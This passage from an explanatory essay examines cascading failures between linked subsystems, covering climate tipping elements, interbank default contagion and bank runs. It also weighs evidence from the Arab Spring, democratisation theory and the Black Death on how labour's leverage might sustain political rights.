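The upper sum runs over the neighbours with a destabilising link to the subsystem, and the lower sum over those with a stabilising link. In both sums, D is the neighbour's probability of being degraded. The recovery probability stays the same.

Take three subsystems with invented values: c is 0.001, r is 0.01, and every link is destabilising with a weight of 10. The formula then gives these results:

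| Arrangement | Equation | Share of time degraded |
|---|---|---|
| No links | D = 1/11 | 9.1% |
| Chain, first subsystem | D₁ = 1/11 | 9.1% |
| Chain, second subsystem | D₂ = (1 + 10D₁)/(11 + 10D₁) | 16.0% |
| Chain, third subsystem | D₃ = (1 + 10D₂)/(11 + 10D₂) | 20.7% |
| One-way ring | D = (1 + 10D)/(11 + 10D) | 27.0% each |
| All six links | D = (1 + 20D)/(11 + 20D) | 54.2% each |

The ring adds one link to the chain, and that link triples the first subsystem's risk because the effects of that subsystem's collapse now return to it through the other two. If the chain ran from labour's leverage to the state and then to culture, a link from culture back to labour would make all three less secure.

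These figures describe the long run. If all three subsystems start intact, each has a 2.2% probability of being degraded after 25 steps without links, and 2.8% with all six links. After 100 steps, the probabilities are about 6% and 15%. The links do little at first because a destabilising link has no effect until the subsystem driving it has collapsed. A short, uneventful record is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the links are.

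The ring's equation simplifies to 10D² + D − 1 = 0, and the equation for all six links to 20D² − 9D − 1 = 0. Each has only one positive solution, so the long-run result does not depend on whether the subsystems started intact or degraded. This differs from the standard tipping equation, in which a subsystem can stay in either of two states under the same forcing. In this model, a degraded subsystem always has the same chance of recovering, and hysteresis can be represented only by a low value of r.

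### What happens when averages replace actual states

A destabilising link does harm only when the driving subsystem is degraded while the driven one is still intact. The formula estimates how often this happens by multiplying the probabilities of these two conditions, as though the subsystems were independent. But the link makes the subsystems more likely to be degraded at the same time. In the chain, the first subsystem is degraded 9.1% of the time overall, but only 6.4% of the time while the second is intact. The formula therefore overestimates the danger to the second subsystem.

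The correct figures come from following the joint state of all three subsystems. With all six links this is easy, because only the number of degraded subsystems, j, matters. *Decay towards the overall-healthy state in SIS epidemics on networks* (2013) gives the rates for an epidemic model of the same form. With the example's numbers, j rises by one at a rate of (3 − j)(0.001 + 0.01j) per step and falls by one at a rate of 0.01j. These rates are a good approximation here because two subsystems rarely change in the same step.

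| Arrangement | Using averages | Using joint states |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, second subsystem | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Chain, third subsystem | 20.7% | 16.8% |
| One-way ring | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| All six links | 54.2% | 29.6% |

Averaging matters most where the links are densest. With all six links it almost doubles the risk.

This direction of error is a general result for destabilising links. In *On bounding exact models of epidemic spread on networks*, Simon and Kiss (2017) proved that, for an epidemic in which people can recover and be reinfected, averaging never underestimates anyone's probability of infection, whatever the links' pattern and weights, provided that no link is protective. Infection in their model comes only from neighbours, but *Containing epidemic outbreaks by message-passing techniques* (2013) reports the same bound for the long-run state of a model that also allows spontaneous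 infection, the counterpart of a subsystem that collapses on its own.

For stabilising links, the error can go the other way. If degradation of the first subsystem in the chain protects the second, again with a weight of 10, the formula lowers the second subsystem's risk from 9.1% to 5.0%, but the joint calculation lowers it only to 8.4%. The protection is strong but exists only while the first subsystem is degraded, which is rare. The rest of the time, the second collapses at its usual rate. The formula instead treats the protection as moderate and always present.

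Averages also do not show how failures cluster. If the three fully linked subsystems were independent and each were degraded 54.2% of the time, all three would be intact together only about 10% of the time. In the joint calculation, all three are intact 54% of the time and all three are degraded 12% of the time. The probability that all three are degraded matters most for cascades, but the formula does not provide it because it gives only a separate probability for each subsystem.

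Simon and Kiss note that the exact model needs 2ᴺ states for N subsystems, which rules it out for large networks. But three subsystems need only eight states and nine need 512. A computer can handle that easily, so there is little reason to accept the error of an approximation for networks this small.

### How expert factors combine

Even with joint states, the formula does not quite reproduce the experts' answers. A degraded neighbour with a weight of 10 multiplies the collapse probability by 11 (1 + 10), and a weight of 1 doubles it, although a factor of 1 in the survey meant no effect. Subtracting 1 from each survey factor to get the weight would fix this. With weights of 9 instead of 10, the averaged result for all six links falls from 54.2% to 50.0%.

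It is less clear which probability the factor should multiply. The experts estimated whether an event would be triggered at all, but Bara and colleagues apply the factor to the chance of collapse in each step. In the example, a permanently degraded neighbour with a weight of 10 makes a subsystem 11 times as likely to collapse in each step, but the subsystem is degraded only 5.8 times as often as in isolation, or 52.4% of the time. Bara and colleagues are right to object to the earlier models, but replacing pressures with probabilities does not by itself preserve the experts' estimates.

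When several neighbours are degraded, Bara and colleagues add their effects, so two neighbours with weights of 10 multiply the collapse probability by 21. If each neighbour multiplied the risk separately, the two together would multiply it by 11 × 11, or 121. Switching from adding to multiplying raises the share of time degraded from 29.6% to 55.8% in the joint calculation with all six links. The survey doesn't show which rule is right, because the experts considered only one earlier event at a time. A survey about political rights would also need questions about combinations, such as how likely free elections would be to end if workers had lost their leverage and the independent press had collapsed.

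### Nine climate subsystems with and without links

Bara and colleagues applied the formula to eight tipping elements and to El Niño, which may not have a threshold. The eight are the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Amazon, tropical coral reefs, the West African monsoon, Arctic winter sea ice and boreal permafrost.

Each step in the model is one year. A subsystem's probability of collapsing in that year depends on the temperature and on how long its collapse takes. For the Atlantic circulation, which the study assumes takes 50 years to collapse, the probability is about 1% a year at its estimated threshold of 4 °C and about 0.002% at 1.4 °C, the lower end of the threshold's range. The study took 17 links from the 2024 review of climate interactions and converted the review's verbal ratings to maximum weights, such as 10 for "strong", 5 for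 "moderate" and 2 for "weak". It then drew 500 random sets of weights and compared the results with a run that had no links.

The links matter most at temperatures near the thresholds. The figures without links in the following table come from the formula for an isolated subsystem with the paper's parameters, and those with links are averages over the 500 sets:

| Subsystem and constant warming | Without links | With links |
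|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation at 3 °C | about 39% | about 70% |
| Greenland ice sheet at 4 to 5 °C | about 91% | about 77% |
| Arctic winter sea ice at 6 °C | about 70% | about 50% |

The cooling that follows a collapse of the Atlantic circulation protects Greenland and the sea ice. Greenland's long-run risk even falls as warming increases from 1.7 to 4 °C, because the circulation becomes much more likely to collapse over that range. The formula tends to overstate both harm and protection, so these differences are probably too large. If warming stays at 1.5 to 2 °C, the two ice sheets and the coral reefs are each more than 90% likely to be degraded in the long run. The links contribute little to that result, because these three have the lowest thresholds.

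"Long run" here means tens of thousands of years. Bara and colleagues also simulated the period up to 2350 under five emission scenarios. Before 2100, the links made little difference, as in the first steps of the three-subsystem example. The coral reefs collapsed first, but they affect no other subsystem in the model. The ice sheets also have low thresholds, but they respond too slowly to start a cascade by 2100. In the two scenarios with the highest emissions, the links raised the Atlantic circulation's risk by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points after 2100 and lowered the Arctic sea ice's risk by 20 to 30 points between 2150 and 2200. Both effects gradually weakened after 2200.

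An anonymous referee noted in *Review report for “A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements”* (2025) that the effect of the links is fairly weak when summed over all nine subsystems. The referee also objected that many of the conclusions follow directly from the assumptions, because if most links are destabilising, they will raise the overall risk. In their published reply, Bara and colleagues accepted that this result does not emerge from the model, but argued that it is still worth knowing that a few strong stabilising links offset much of the added risk without cancelling it.

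They also presented the framework as evidence against the suggestion that a collapse of West Antarctica could protect the Atlantic circulation and so prevent a wider cascade. The framework isn't well suited to testing this, because the protection in Sinet and colleagues' simulations depended on timing, and a link in this framework has a single weight in any one run. A subsystem with only two states also can't influence others through partial damage, so the hopping described earlier can't occur in the exact version of the model.

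The assumption about recovery may affect the results more than any link does. Almost no data on recovery exist, so Bara and colleagues assumed that it takes ten times as long as collapse at every temperature. Under this assumption, an Atlantic circulation without links to other subsystems is degraded half of the time at about 3.2 °C, which is 0.8 °C below the threshold they gave it. The links lower its effective threshold by only about 0.4 °C. They acknowledge that making recovery depend on temperature could change the long-run results more than all the links do.

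### Uncertain strengths, uncertain signs and missing links

Not knowing a link's strength, not knowing whether it helps or harms, and not knowing whether it exists each affect the results differently.

Uncertainty about strength is the easiest to handle, because researchers can vary a weight within a range and see how much the results change. In the three-subsystem example with all six links, weights between 1 and 10 give a joint result between 10.7% and 29.6%. Rosser, Winkelmann and Wunderling (2024), in *Polar ice sheets are decisive contributors to uncertainty in climate tipping projections*, did this for a network of six climate subsystems. They used the kind of equation that Bara and colleagues criticise, with links added to the state, and varied all 24 thresholds, response times and link strengths at once. For each of these inputs, they calculated how much of the variation in the number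 of changed subsystems would remain, on average, if all the others were known.

At 1.5 °C of warming, the thresholds of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets contributed most to the variation. At 4 °C, when most subsystems tip anyway, the main contributors were Greenland's threshold and the strength of the stabilising link from the Atlantic circulation to Greenland. Response times hardly mattered at either temperature, as expected in runs lasting 100,000 years. Better estimates of link strengths would therefore do little to narrow the projections at 1.5 °C while the ice sheets' thresholds remain so uncertain.

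An uncertain sign is harder to summarise, because an average over both possibilities may describe neither. In the chain, a destabilising link with a weight of 10 raises the second subsystem's risk from 9.1% to 14.1%, and a stabilising link with the same weight lowers it to 8.4%. If both signs are equally likely, the average is about 11%, which suggests a slight danger even though the link is either substantially dangerous or slightly protective. The link from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon has an unclear sign, and Bara and colleagues drew its weight from between −5 and 5. Their average therefore mixes cases where the link protects the forest with cases where it harms it. Simulating each combination of signs separately, as Wunderling and colleagues did, takes more runs but shows which results depend on the sign.

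The same applies to the link from labour's leverage to political rights, which could be destabilising or stabilising. Averaging over the two signs would make losing leverage appear to have little effect, even if each possible effect were large.

Missing links are the most troublesome because a model can't vary the strength of a link it doesn't contain, so the link adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty, however important it really is. Bara and colleagues discarded two of the review's 19 links because neither the sign nor the strength was clear. That amounts to setting both weights to zero, which is a more definite claim than the evidence supports. One of the discarded links was the only one to the Indian summer monsoon, which therefore dropped out of the network.

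Rosser and colleagues estimated the possible damage by deleting links and subsystems one at a time. Their results at 1.5 °C of warming include the following:

| What they deleted | Change in the average number of subsystems that tip or change state |
|---|---|
| Link from the Atlantic circulation to Greenland | +38% |
| Link from Greenland to West Antarctica | −7.5% |
| Greenland ice sheet | −46% |
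| Atlantic circulation | −37% |

The first link matters so much because it stabilises Greenland, which can otherwise help tip other subsystems. Deleting a typical destabilising link changed the total by only 5 to 10%. A map that misses one strong stabilising link can therefore be less accurate than one that misses several destabilising links.

Deleting a subsystem lowers the total partly because that subsystem can no longer tip. To separate this from the effect on the others, Rosser and colleagues also kept each subsystem in the simulation but left it, in turn, out of the count. The total then fell by at most 40%, compared with up to 58% when they deleted a subsystem entirely. When they deleted the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and El Niño no longer changed at 1.5 °C, but Greenland and the Arctic summer sea ice changed more often.

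Rosser and colleagues conclude that climate modellers may gain more by adding a crude version of a missing subsystem, such as an ice sheet, than by refining the subsystems already in their models. They caution that their simple model should not be used for climate projections. Their advice is still somewhat relevant to a model of society, where no review has yet listed the links, let alone rated them. A precise estimate of how strongly labour's leverage affects political rights would be of limited use in a model that left out, for example, a welfare system able to protect both.

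## Contagion between banks

The links between banks are debts of known size, unlike the links in the climate models. A bank's threshold is its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. In what economists call default contagion, a failed bank pays its creditors less than it owes them. If a creditor bank loses more than its capital, it fails too and pays its own creditors less.

### Clearing payments

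What a bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it, and their payments may depend on its own. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this circularity by solving for all the payments at once. In their solution, each bank pays the smaller of two amounts:

payment = min(what the bank owes, its outside assets + what other banks pay it)

They proved that a consistent set of such "clearing payments" always exists and that it is unique under mild conditions. The conditions exclude cases such as two banks that owe each other 100 and have nothing else. Both could pay 100, 50 or nothing, and the accounts would balance in each case.

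*A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) describes how to find the payments. The calculation starts from the assumption that every bank pays in full. Any bank that cannot meet its debts even then is certain to fail. The next round uses the reduced payments of the failed banks to check whether others now fall short, and the process repeats until no new bank fails. The first round finds the banks that fail through their own losses, and later rounds find those that fail only because others did. This makes it easy to separate a common driver from a cascade, which is hard to do in politics.

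### Ten banks and two losses

In a simple example, ten identical banks each have 210 in outside assets, such as mortgages, and have lent 100 to other banks. Each owes 200 to depositors and 100 to other banks, which leaves capital of 10. The debt to other banks is junior, so it is repaid only from what remains after depositors have been paid in full.

One bank now loses 85 on its mortgages. Its capital covers 10, so it pays the other banks 75 less than it owes. Suppose the debts form a ring, in which each bank owes its full 100 to the next. The second bank loses 75, covers 10 and passes on 65. The third passes on 55, and so on down to the eighth, which passes on 5. The ninth can absorb that, so eight banks fail. If the first bank instead owes equal amounts to the other nine, each loses about 8.3 and survives.

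If the loss is 110, spreading the debt becomes a disadvantage. The first bank cannot repay the other banks anything, so each of the nine loses about 11.1, and all ten banks fail. If the banks lend to one another only in pairs, only the first bank and its partner fail, and the other eight lose nothing.

| Pattern of debts | Failures after a loss of 85 | Failures after a loss of 110 | Part of the 110 that depositors bear |
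|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread evenly | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Pairs | 2 | 2 | 90 |

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved the general result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. If every bank owes the other banks the same total, and that total is large enough, the critical loss equals the number of banks times the capital of each, or 100 in the example. For smaller losses, the ring is the most fragile pattern and an even spread of debts is the safest. For larger losses, both are as fragile as any pattern can be, and a network is safer if it contains a group of banks with very weak ties to the rest.

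A loss can fall on the capital of other banks or on senior creditors. Spreading it evenly makes the best use of the banks' capital. But once the loss exceeds all the capital in the system, senior creditors have to bear some of it, and they bear more in a fragmented network, which leaves less for the other banks. Several smaller losses can have the same effect as one large one. If two of the ten banks are hit, the critical loss for each is 50.

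For patterns between these extremes, Acemoglu and colleagues define a "harmonic distance" between banks. It is based on a random walk that starts at one bank and repeatedly moves to one of the current bank's debtors, with a probability proportional to the size of the debt. The distance is the average number of moves needed to reach the bank that suffered the loss. If that bank cannot pay even its depositors in full, every bank closer than a critical distance fails. In the example, the critical distance is 10, the debt of 100 divided by the capital of 10. With evenly spread debts, each move has a one-in-nine chance of reaching the bank that suffered the loss, so every other bank is at a distance of 9 and fails. With pairs, a walk that starts in another pair never reaches that bank, so the distance is infinite. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the standard measures of a bank's centrality,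 which suit proportional influences, may misidentify the most dangerous banks.

### Failures that are rare but total

In the ten-bank example, we know the size of the loss and who owes whom. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) asked what happens when the debts are random and one randomly chosen bank fails. They simulated 1,000 banks. Each bank held 80% of its assets outside the banking system and 20% in loans to other banks, and had capital equal to 4% of its assets. They assumed that a failed bank pays other banks nothing.

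A bank that has lent to j others in equal amounts loses 20%/j of its assets when one of them fails. It fails too if this loss exceeds 4%, so only banks with one to four debtors are vulnerable to a single failure. As in Watts's model, contagion requires enough links and enough vulnerable banks. Gai and Kapadia counted an episode as contagion if more than 5% of banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 80% when banks had three to four debtors on average.

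When banks had more than eight debtors on average, contagion occurred in at most five of 1,000 trials, but every bank failed in each of those trials. The collapses spread as in Whitney's finite networks. A bank with nine debtors loses 2.2% of its assets each time a debtor fails, so it survives the first failure but not the second. The shocks that caused contagion looked no different beforehand from the 995 or more that did not. In the later version of the paper, Gai and Kapadia (2010) argue that this is why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to its future resilience.

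Their simulations vary the number of loans but keep the total amount fixed. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, varied the two separately. They model organisations that own parts of one another. Let c be the share of each organisation that belongs to others, and d the number of owners among whom that share is divided. When an organisation fails, each of its direct owners bears at least this fraction of the cost:

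c × (1 − c) / d

The factor c/d is the owner's stake. The factor 1 − c appears because others partly own the owner and bear some of its losses. With ten owners, the fraction is 2.5% if c is 0.5, but only 0.9% if c is 0.1 or 0.9.

Elliott and colleagues simulated networks of 100 organisations, each half-owned by the others. They wiped out one organisation's own assets and assumed that any organisation losing more than 7% of its value would fail. When organisations had three owners or fewer on average, less than 20% of them failed, because the network was split into disconnected parts. With five to 15 owners, cascades were large. With more, they shrank again, because no organisation depended much on any other. Raising the share of each organisation owned by the others from 10% to 50% made cascades larger, but at much higher shares the first failure became less likely, since each organisation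 relied less on its own assets. A network can therefore become more connected through either more exposures or larger ones, and the two have different effects.

In real banking systems, unlike these random networks, a few large banks have many links and most have few. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, find that contagion risk first rises and then falls as a network becomes denser and more regular. They also find that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real systems are particularly prone to contagion when banks are similar in size and capital.

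### Contagion without direct debts

Banks can also harm one another without owing one another anything. One way is through a fire sale, when a bank in trouble sells assets quickly and drives down their price, making every other bank that holds them poorer. In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar study banks that sell assets after a loss to restore their usual ratio of assets to capital. The sales can be much larger than the loss. If a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 loses 2, it is left with assets of 98 and capital of 8. To return to a ratio of ten to one, it has to sell assets worth 18 and use the proceeds to repay debt.

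Gai and Kapadia added fire sales to their simulations by assuming that prices fall by 10% when failed banks sell a tenth of the system's outside assets. Selling about 5% of the assets therefore lowers prices by 5%. A bank with 80% of its balance sheet in such assets then loses 4% of its balance sheet, which is all of its capital. So once roughly one bank in 20 has failed and sold its assets, the rest are insolvent even if they never lent to a failed bank. In the simulations, fire sales made contagion modestly larger and possible in somewhat more networks. The change was small partly because contagion already reached most banks without them. Gai and Kapadia point out that real banks sell assets before they fail, so the simulations probably understate the effect. The asset price has the same role in a fire sale as the global temperature has in the climate models with feedback.

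A loss of confidence can also spread losses between banks. If creditors begin to doubt that a bank can pay, the market value of its debt falls. A creditor that records its assets at market prices has to book the loss at once, even though the bank hasn't missed a payment. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, that about two thirds of the losses from counterparties' credit risk in 2007–09 were markdowns of this kind and the rest came from actual defaults.

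Markdowns also allow hopping. In the ten-bank ring, the ninth bank loses 5 but still pays its creditors in full, so it passes no loss on. If its creditors mark down its debt because it has lost half its capital, the tenth bank also takes a loss and might fail even though the ninth survives.

Confidence can determine which of two outcomes occurs. In an example from Elliott and colleagues, two organisations each own half of the other. An organisation fails if its value drops below 50, and its failure destroys a further 50. Suppose each has assets of 60. If neither fails, both are worth 60. If one fails, the other bears a third of the failure cost, its value drops to about 43, and it fails too. The same assets are therefore consistent with both organisations surviving or both failing, as in the standard tipping equation. The failure cost makes this possible. In the simple clearing model, default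 destroys nothing and only determines who bears the loss.

### How much contagion direct debts cause

Glasserman and Young compared a network of banks with the same banks after removing their debts to one another. For a bank with capital w, let λ be the ratio of its outside assets to its capital, and β the share of its liabilities that it owes to other financial institutions. Through debts alone, its failure cannot bring down a group of banks whose combined capital exceeds

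β × (λ − 1) × w

The bank's losses on its outside assets can exceed its capital by at most (λ − 1) × w, and at most a share β of that excess falls on other institutions. For the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test, β × (λ − 1) averaged 3.2. A typical bank could therefore bring down other institutions only if their combined capital was at most 3.2 times its own, and only by losing nearly all its outside assets.

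They also derived a limit on expected losses. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing through its own losses, the debts among these European banks raise the total expected loss by no more than 1.75%. If bankruptcy also destroys value equal to half of each bank's shortfall, the limit rises to 4.2%. These limits hold for any pattern of debts. But they apply only to the average loss, and a collapse of every bank once in several hundred shocks may add little to that average.

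Glasserman and Young also asked whether one of Europe's five largest banks was more likely to bring down two others in the top 50 than those two were to fail from their own losses. The banks' own losses were the more likely cause unless both banks were near the bottom of the list. This comparison assumed that losses at different banks are independent, but real banks tend to suffer losses together, which should make it even more likely that both would fail from their own losses.

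Much of the difference between these findings and the ten-bank example, in which one loss brings down every bank, comes from who has first claim on a failed bank's assets. Glasserman and Young give all creditors equal rank. If the ten-bank example does the same, the first bank pays 75% of every debt after the loss of 85. Depositors now bear 50 of the 75 left unpaid, and other banks only 25. In the ring, two banks fail instead of eight. When debts are spread evenly, no loss at a single bank can bring down another, because even if that bank's outside assets become worthless, each of the other nine loses only about 7.4.

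Glasserman and Young object to ranking creditors by type, because both banks and non-financial firms hold bank debt and deposits. Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in effect, that leaving out senior claims limits the size of the shocks and so the extent of contagion. Both points are fair. Many countries put depositors ahead of other creditors, and secured lenders can usually claim their collateral first. The right assumption therefore depends on a country's laws and the contracts its banks use.

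Gai and Kapadia report that simulations with data on actual loans also showed relatively little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

This happened in the 2008 crisis, when a direct debt started a run on money market funds and fear spread it much further than the debt could have. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of the fund's assets. This small loss was enough to push the fund's share price below the dollar that investors had come to expect, and they withdrew money from similar funds until the US Treasury guaranteed the funds.

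Direct debts between banks hardly mattered in the bank runs of 2023. In March, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities that had lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later and First Republic Bank in May. Large uninsured deposits made all three vulnerable. Higher interest rates were a common driver that put pressure on many banks at once, but the timing of the run on Signature is hard to explain without the closure of Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors seem to have treated one bank's failure as information about similar banks.

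### Ways to stop a cascade

Regulators can require more capital, limit how much one bank may lend to another, or move trades to a clearing house. The ten-bank example shows how differently these work. The table assumes evenly spread debts and a loss of 110:

| Change | Banks that fail | Depositors' loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Capital of 15 instead of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| No bank lends more than 9 to any other | 1 | 19 |
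| All debts between banks cancel out | 1 | 100 |

Capital is the most general remedy. It helps in every pattern of debts, although by different amounts. In the ring, after a loss of 85, capital of 15 reduces the number of failures from eight to five. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, a single debtor's failure can bring down banks with up to six debtors when capital is 3%, but only those with up to three when it is 5%. Capital also protects against falling prices and markdowns, because it absorbs losses from any source. However, a recession can erode capital at every bank at the same time. The critical loss then falls, and a pattern of debts that used to contain losses begins to spread them.

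An exposure limit works only if it is lower than the lender's capital. In the example, each bank has lent about 11.1 to each of the others, so a limit of 12 would change nothing, while a limit of 9 stops the cascade, partly because it cuts each bank's total lending to the others from 100 to 81. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that increasing all debts between banks in proportion makes a network more fragile, whatever its pattern. They mention the limits on exposure to a single counterparty in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. Such a limit protects against one failure at a time, but if two banks failed together and paid nothing, each of the others would lose 18 and fail.

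A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and sets what each member owes against what others owe it. In the example, every bank owes exactly as much as it has lent, so complete netting would cancel all the debts and no bank could bring down another. But depositors would lose 100 instead of 10, because no junior debt would be left to take losses before them. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks* notes that, in general, clearing changes who gets paid first and may in effect make customers outside the arrangement junior. A clearing house is also a new hub. It collects collateral from its members to cover defaults, but if the collateral ran out, the losses could reach all the members at once.

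Exposure limits and clearing houses do little against a fire sale or a run. Authorities have usually stopped runs with guarantees, as the US government did in March 2023 when it protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. They can also rescue banks in the middle of a cascade. Elliott and colleagues note that failures come in waves, each caused by the earlier ones, so saving every bank in one wave prevents all later waves. Intervening is cheapest in a wave with few banks. But an organisation that expects its partners to rescue it may gain by making its own failure more likely and more costly, because that improves its bargaining position when it asks for help.

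### What does not carry over to society

Financial links can be measured in principle, but it took the 2007–09 crisis to prompt better measurement. During the crisis, regulators and market participants had very limited information about who owed what to whom, according to *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2015). Researchers have since obtained much better data. For example, *CoMap* (Covi, Gorpe and Kok, 2019) maps the large exposures of banks in the euro area. Labour's leverage and political rights are harder to measure even in principle, because they have no common unit.

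Banks also divide a loss among themselves. If a failed bank owes nine creditors 75 more than it can pay, each loses about 8.3, and a tenth creditor would reduce the loss to 7.5. Political influence does not divide in this way. If workers lose their leverage, a government may stop depending on their taxes and a newspaper may stop depending on their subscriptions, and neither change makes the other smaller. Spreading a debt among more banks protects them against small losses, but connecting labour to more institutions would not protect those institutions in this way. A wide range of supports may still protect a government in other ways.

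A balance sheet also limits the damage one bank can do. In the example, a bank can cost the others at most the 100 it owes them, however much it loses itself. Glasserman and Young's results depend on such a limit, and no such limit is known for the effect of one domain on another. Glasserman and Young's low figures are therefore no reason to think that a collapse of labour's leverage would be contained. Gai and Kapadia's total collapses also depend on the arithmetic of loans and capital, so they don't show that such a collapse would spread.

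Gai and Kapadia keep the network fixed during a crisis because contagion spreads too fast for banks to change their lending. But if a loss of leverage took 10 or 20 years, people would have time to alter the links between subsystems by founding parties, changing tax systems or building new organisations.

Bank runs and political protests have nearly opposite incentives. Runs may still look like the best financial model for politics, because they depend on what people expect others to do, as in Kuran's model of revolutions. But fear makes depositors hurry, since those who withdraw early get all their money back, whereas it makes people wait to protest against a government that is curtailing rights, since the earliest protesters take the greatest risk.

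## Evidence that economic, political and cultural shifts trigger one another

Researchers cannot directly measure how close a country is to revolution, so to test for cascades in society they have to estimate both thresholds and links from indirect signs. Brummitt and colleagues tried to do this for the Arab Spring. Most of the other evidence comes from economists and political scientists who were not looking for cascades and measured only one link, usually from labour to politics.

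### Protests across the Arab world

Brummitt and colleagues apply their model to protest by defining a country's state x as the share of its people who are protesting. They suggest two ways protest in one country could push another towards its threshold. A successful opposition could send money to its counterpart abroad, which could then offer its own supporters more. People who share an Arab identity could also feel more obliged to act on their opposition once others with that identity were doing so.

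The researchers had no direct measure of closeness to a threshold, so they used unemployment, which had predicted the dates of the protests better than the many other national statistics they tried. Testing that many statistics is likely to produce a match by chance. A single unrelated statistic would show a relation as strong as the one with unemployment about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 46%.

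For the links, they used shared borders and a list of the five foreign countries where each country's Facebook users had the most friends. They then checked how often the patterns they found would occur if the protest dates were random:

| Pattern | How often it occurred | Probability with random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Border with a country that protested earlier | 11 of 20 countries | 0.02 |
| Facebook link from a country that protested earlier | 14 of 20 countries | 0.16 |
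| The same, leaving out the latest protests | 10 of 16 countries | 0.06 |
| Apparent hops over a country | 10 chains | about 0.07 |

The border result is the strongest, but it is based on 20 countries and treats the island of Bahrain as a neighbour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Facebook lists date from 2012, after the protests had begun, so the protests may have caused some of the friendships.

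In this test, a hop is a chain of three countries in which protests begin in the first, then in the third, and later or never in the second. The third must also have no direct Facebook link from any country that protested earlier. One of the ten chains runs from Egypt through Saudi Arabia to Bahrain. Six of the ten end in Bahrain and three in Oman, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Two, both from Jordan to Oman, are doubtful because people in those countries often telephoned each other, so protest could have spread directly. In the other eight, news media could have spread protest directly from the first country to the third.

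Brummitt and colleagues also report that the countries at the two ends of these chains were closer to their thresholds than the ones in the middle, as hopping requires. But they measured closeness by unemployment, which they had chosen because countries with higher unemployment protested earlier. Since the middle country in a hop protests last by definition, one would expect higher unemployment at the ends even without hopping.

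The study shows how one could apply the model to politics, but gives little reason to think the model is correct. It also reduces each country's protests to a starting date, which makes any change look sudden. If the relation with unemployment is real, it concerns a different danger from the one gradual disempowerment raises, because in these countries a weak labour market mainly threatened autocratic rulers.

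### Why rulers might share power with workers

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the results on bank networks, and James Robinson developed the best-known formal theory of how labour's leverage could produce political rights. In a simple version, the rich receive a share θ of national income and hold all political power. The poor can revolt, which destroys a share μ of national income and leaves them with the rest. Without a revolt they receive 1 − θ, and with one they receive 1 − μ, so they revolt if

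θ > μ

Suppose the rich receive 50% of national income and a revolt would destroy 40% of it. The poor would gain by revolting, since they would have 60% instead of 50%. The rich can prevent this by handing over another 10%, but a promise to keep paying is believable only while the threat lasts. If the poor can organise a revolt only in unusual times, such as a war or a deep recession, they know the payments will stop afterwards. The rich then have to offer something harder to take back, such as the vote, which gives the poor control over future taxes. If the threat is permanent, the rich may be able to keep paying without ever extending the vote.

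The theory has something like both a threshold and hysteresis. Rulers give up nothing while θ is below μ, but a small change past that point can force them to extend the vote. The vote then survives after the threat has passed, which is why the poor accept it. But in the theory the rich can also take the vote back through a coup when they would gain more than they lose. If workers lost the ability to revolt or strike, the rich would lose less by staging a coup. Whether that would be enough to make a coup worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a modern democracy.

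### Labour scarcity after the Black Death

The Black Death of 1347–1351 killed an estimated 30 to 60% of Europe's population but left land and buildings intact, so labour became scarce. In Western Europe, real wages stayed higher for about 250 years. Death rates varied greatly between places, and almost at random among places with similar access to trade routes. Researchers can therefore compare later politics in German regions that lost many workers with later politics in regions that lost few.

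The comparison uses an exposure score that adds up towns' recorded death rates, giving nearer towns more weight. Nearby towns matter because workers from a healthy area could replace those who died in a neighbouring one. The table below gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between a typical district and one more exposed than five sixths of the others. The ranges come from different ways of weighting distance and, for landholding and the 1871 vote, from models with and without control variables.

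| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Inequality of landholding, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | −10.6 to −14.1 percentage points |
| Nazi vote, 1930 | −1.7 to −2.8 percentage points |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | −3.4 to −8.8 percentage points |

The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the landed aristocracy and rejected popular democracy. More exposed districts had fewer disputes over broken election rules. In a sample of 325 towns, more exposed towns were more likely to introduce elections for mayors or councils between 1300 and 1500, although this result is less certain with control variables.

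In the proposed explanation, the outcome depended on whether the loss of workers passed a threshold. After a moderate loss, landlords could still agree not to hire one another's peasants, and could afford to police those who remained. After a very large loss, each landlord gained so much by poaching peasants that such agreements collapsed, and serfdom gave way to paid labour. Peasants who were free to move then acquired land and local self-government, and over generations they became less deferential to the nobility. On this account, a small rise in workers' bargaining power might even have led to harsher coercion. However, the estimates in the table are based on the assumption that each additional unit of exposure has the same effect, so they don't show whether there was a critical death rate or whether coercion grew harsher below it.

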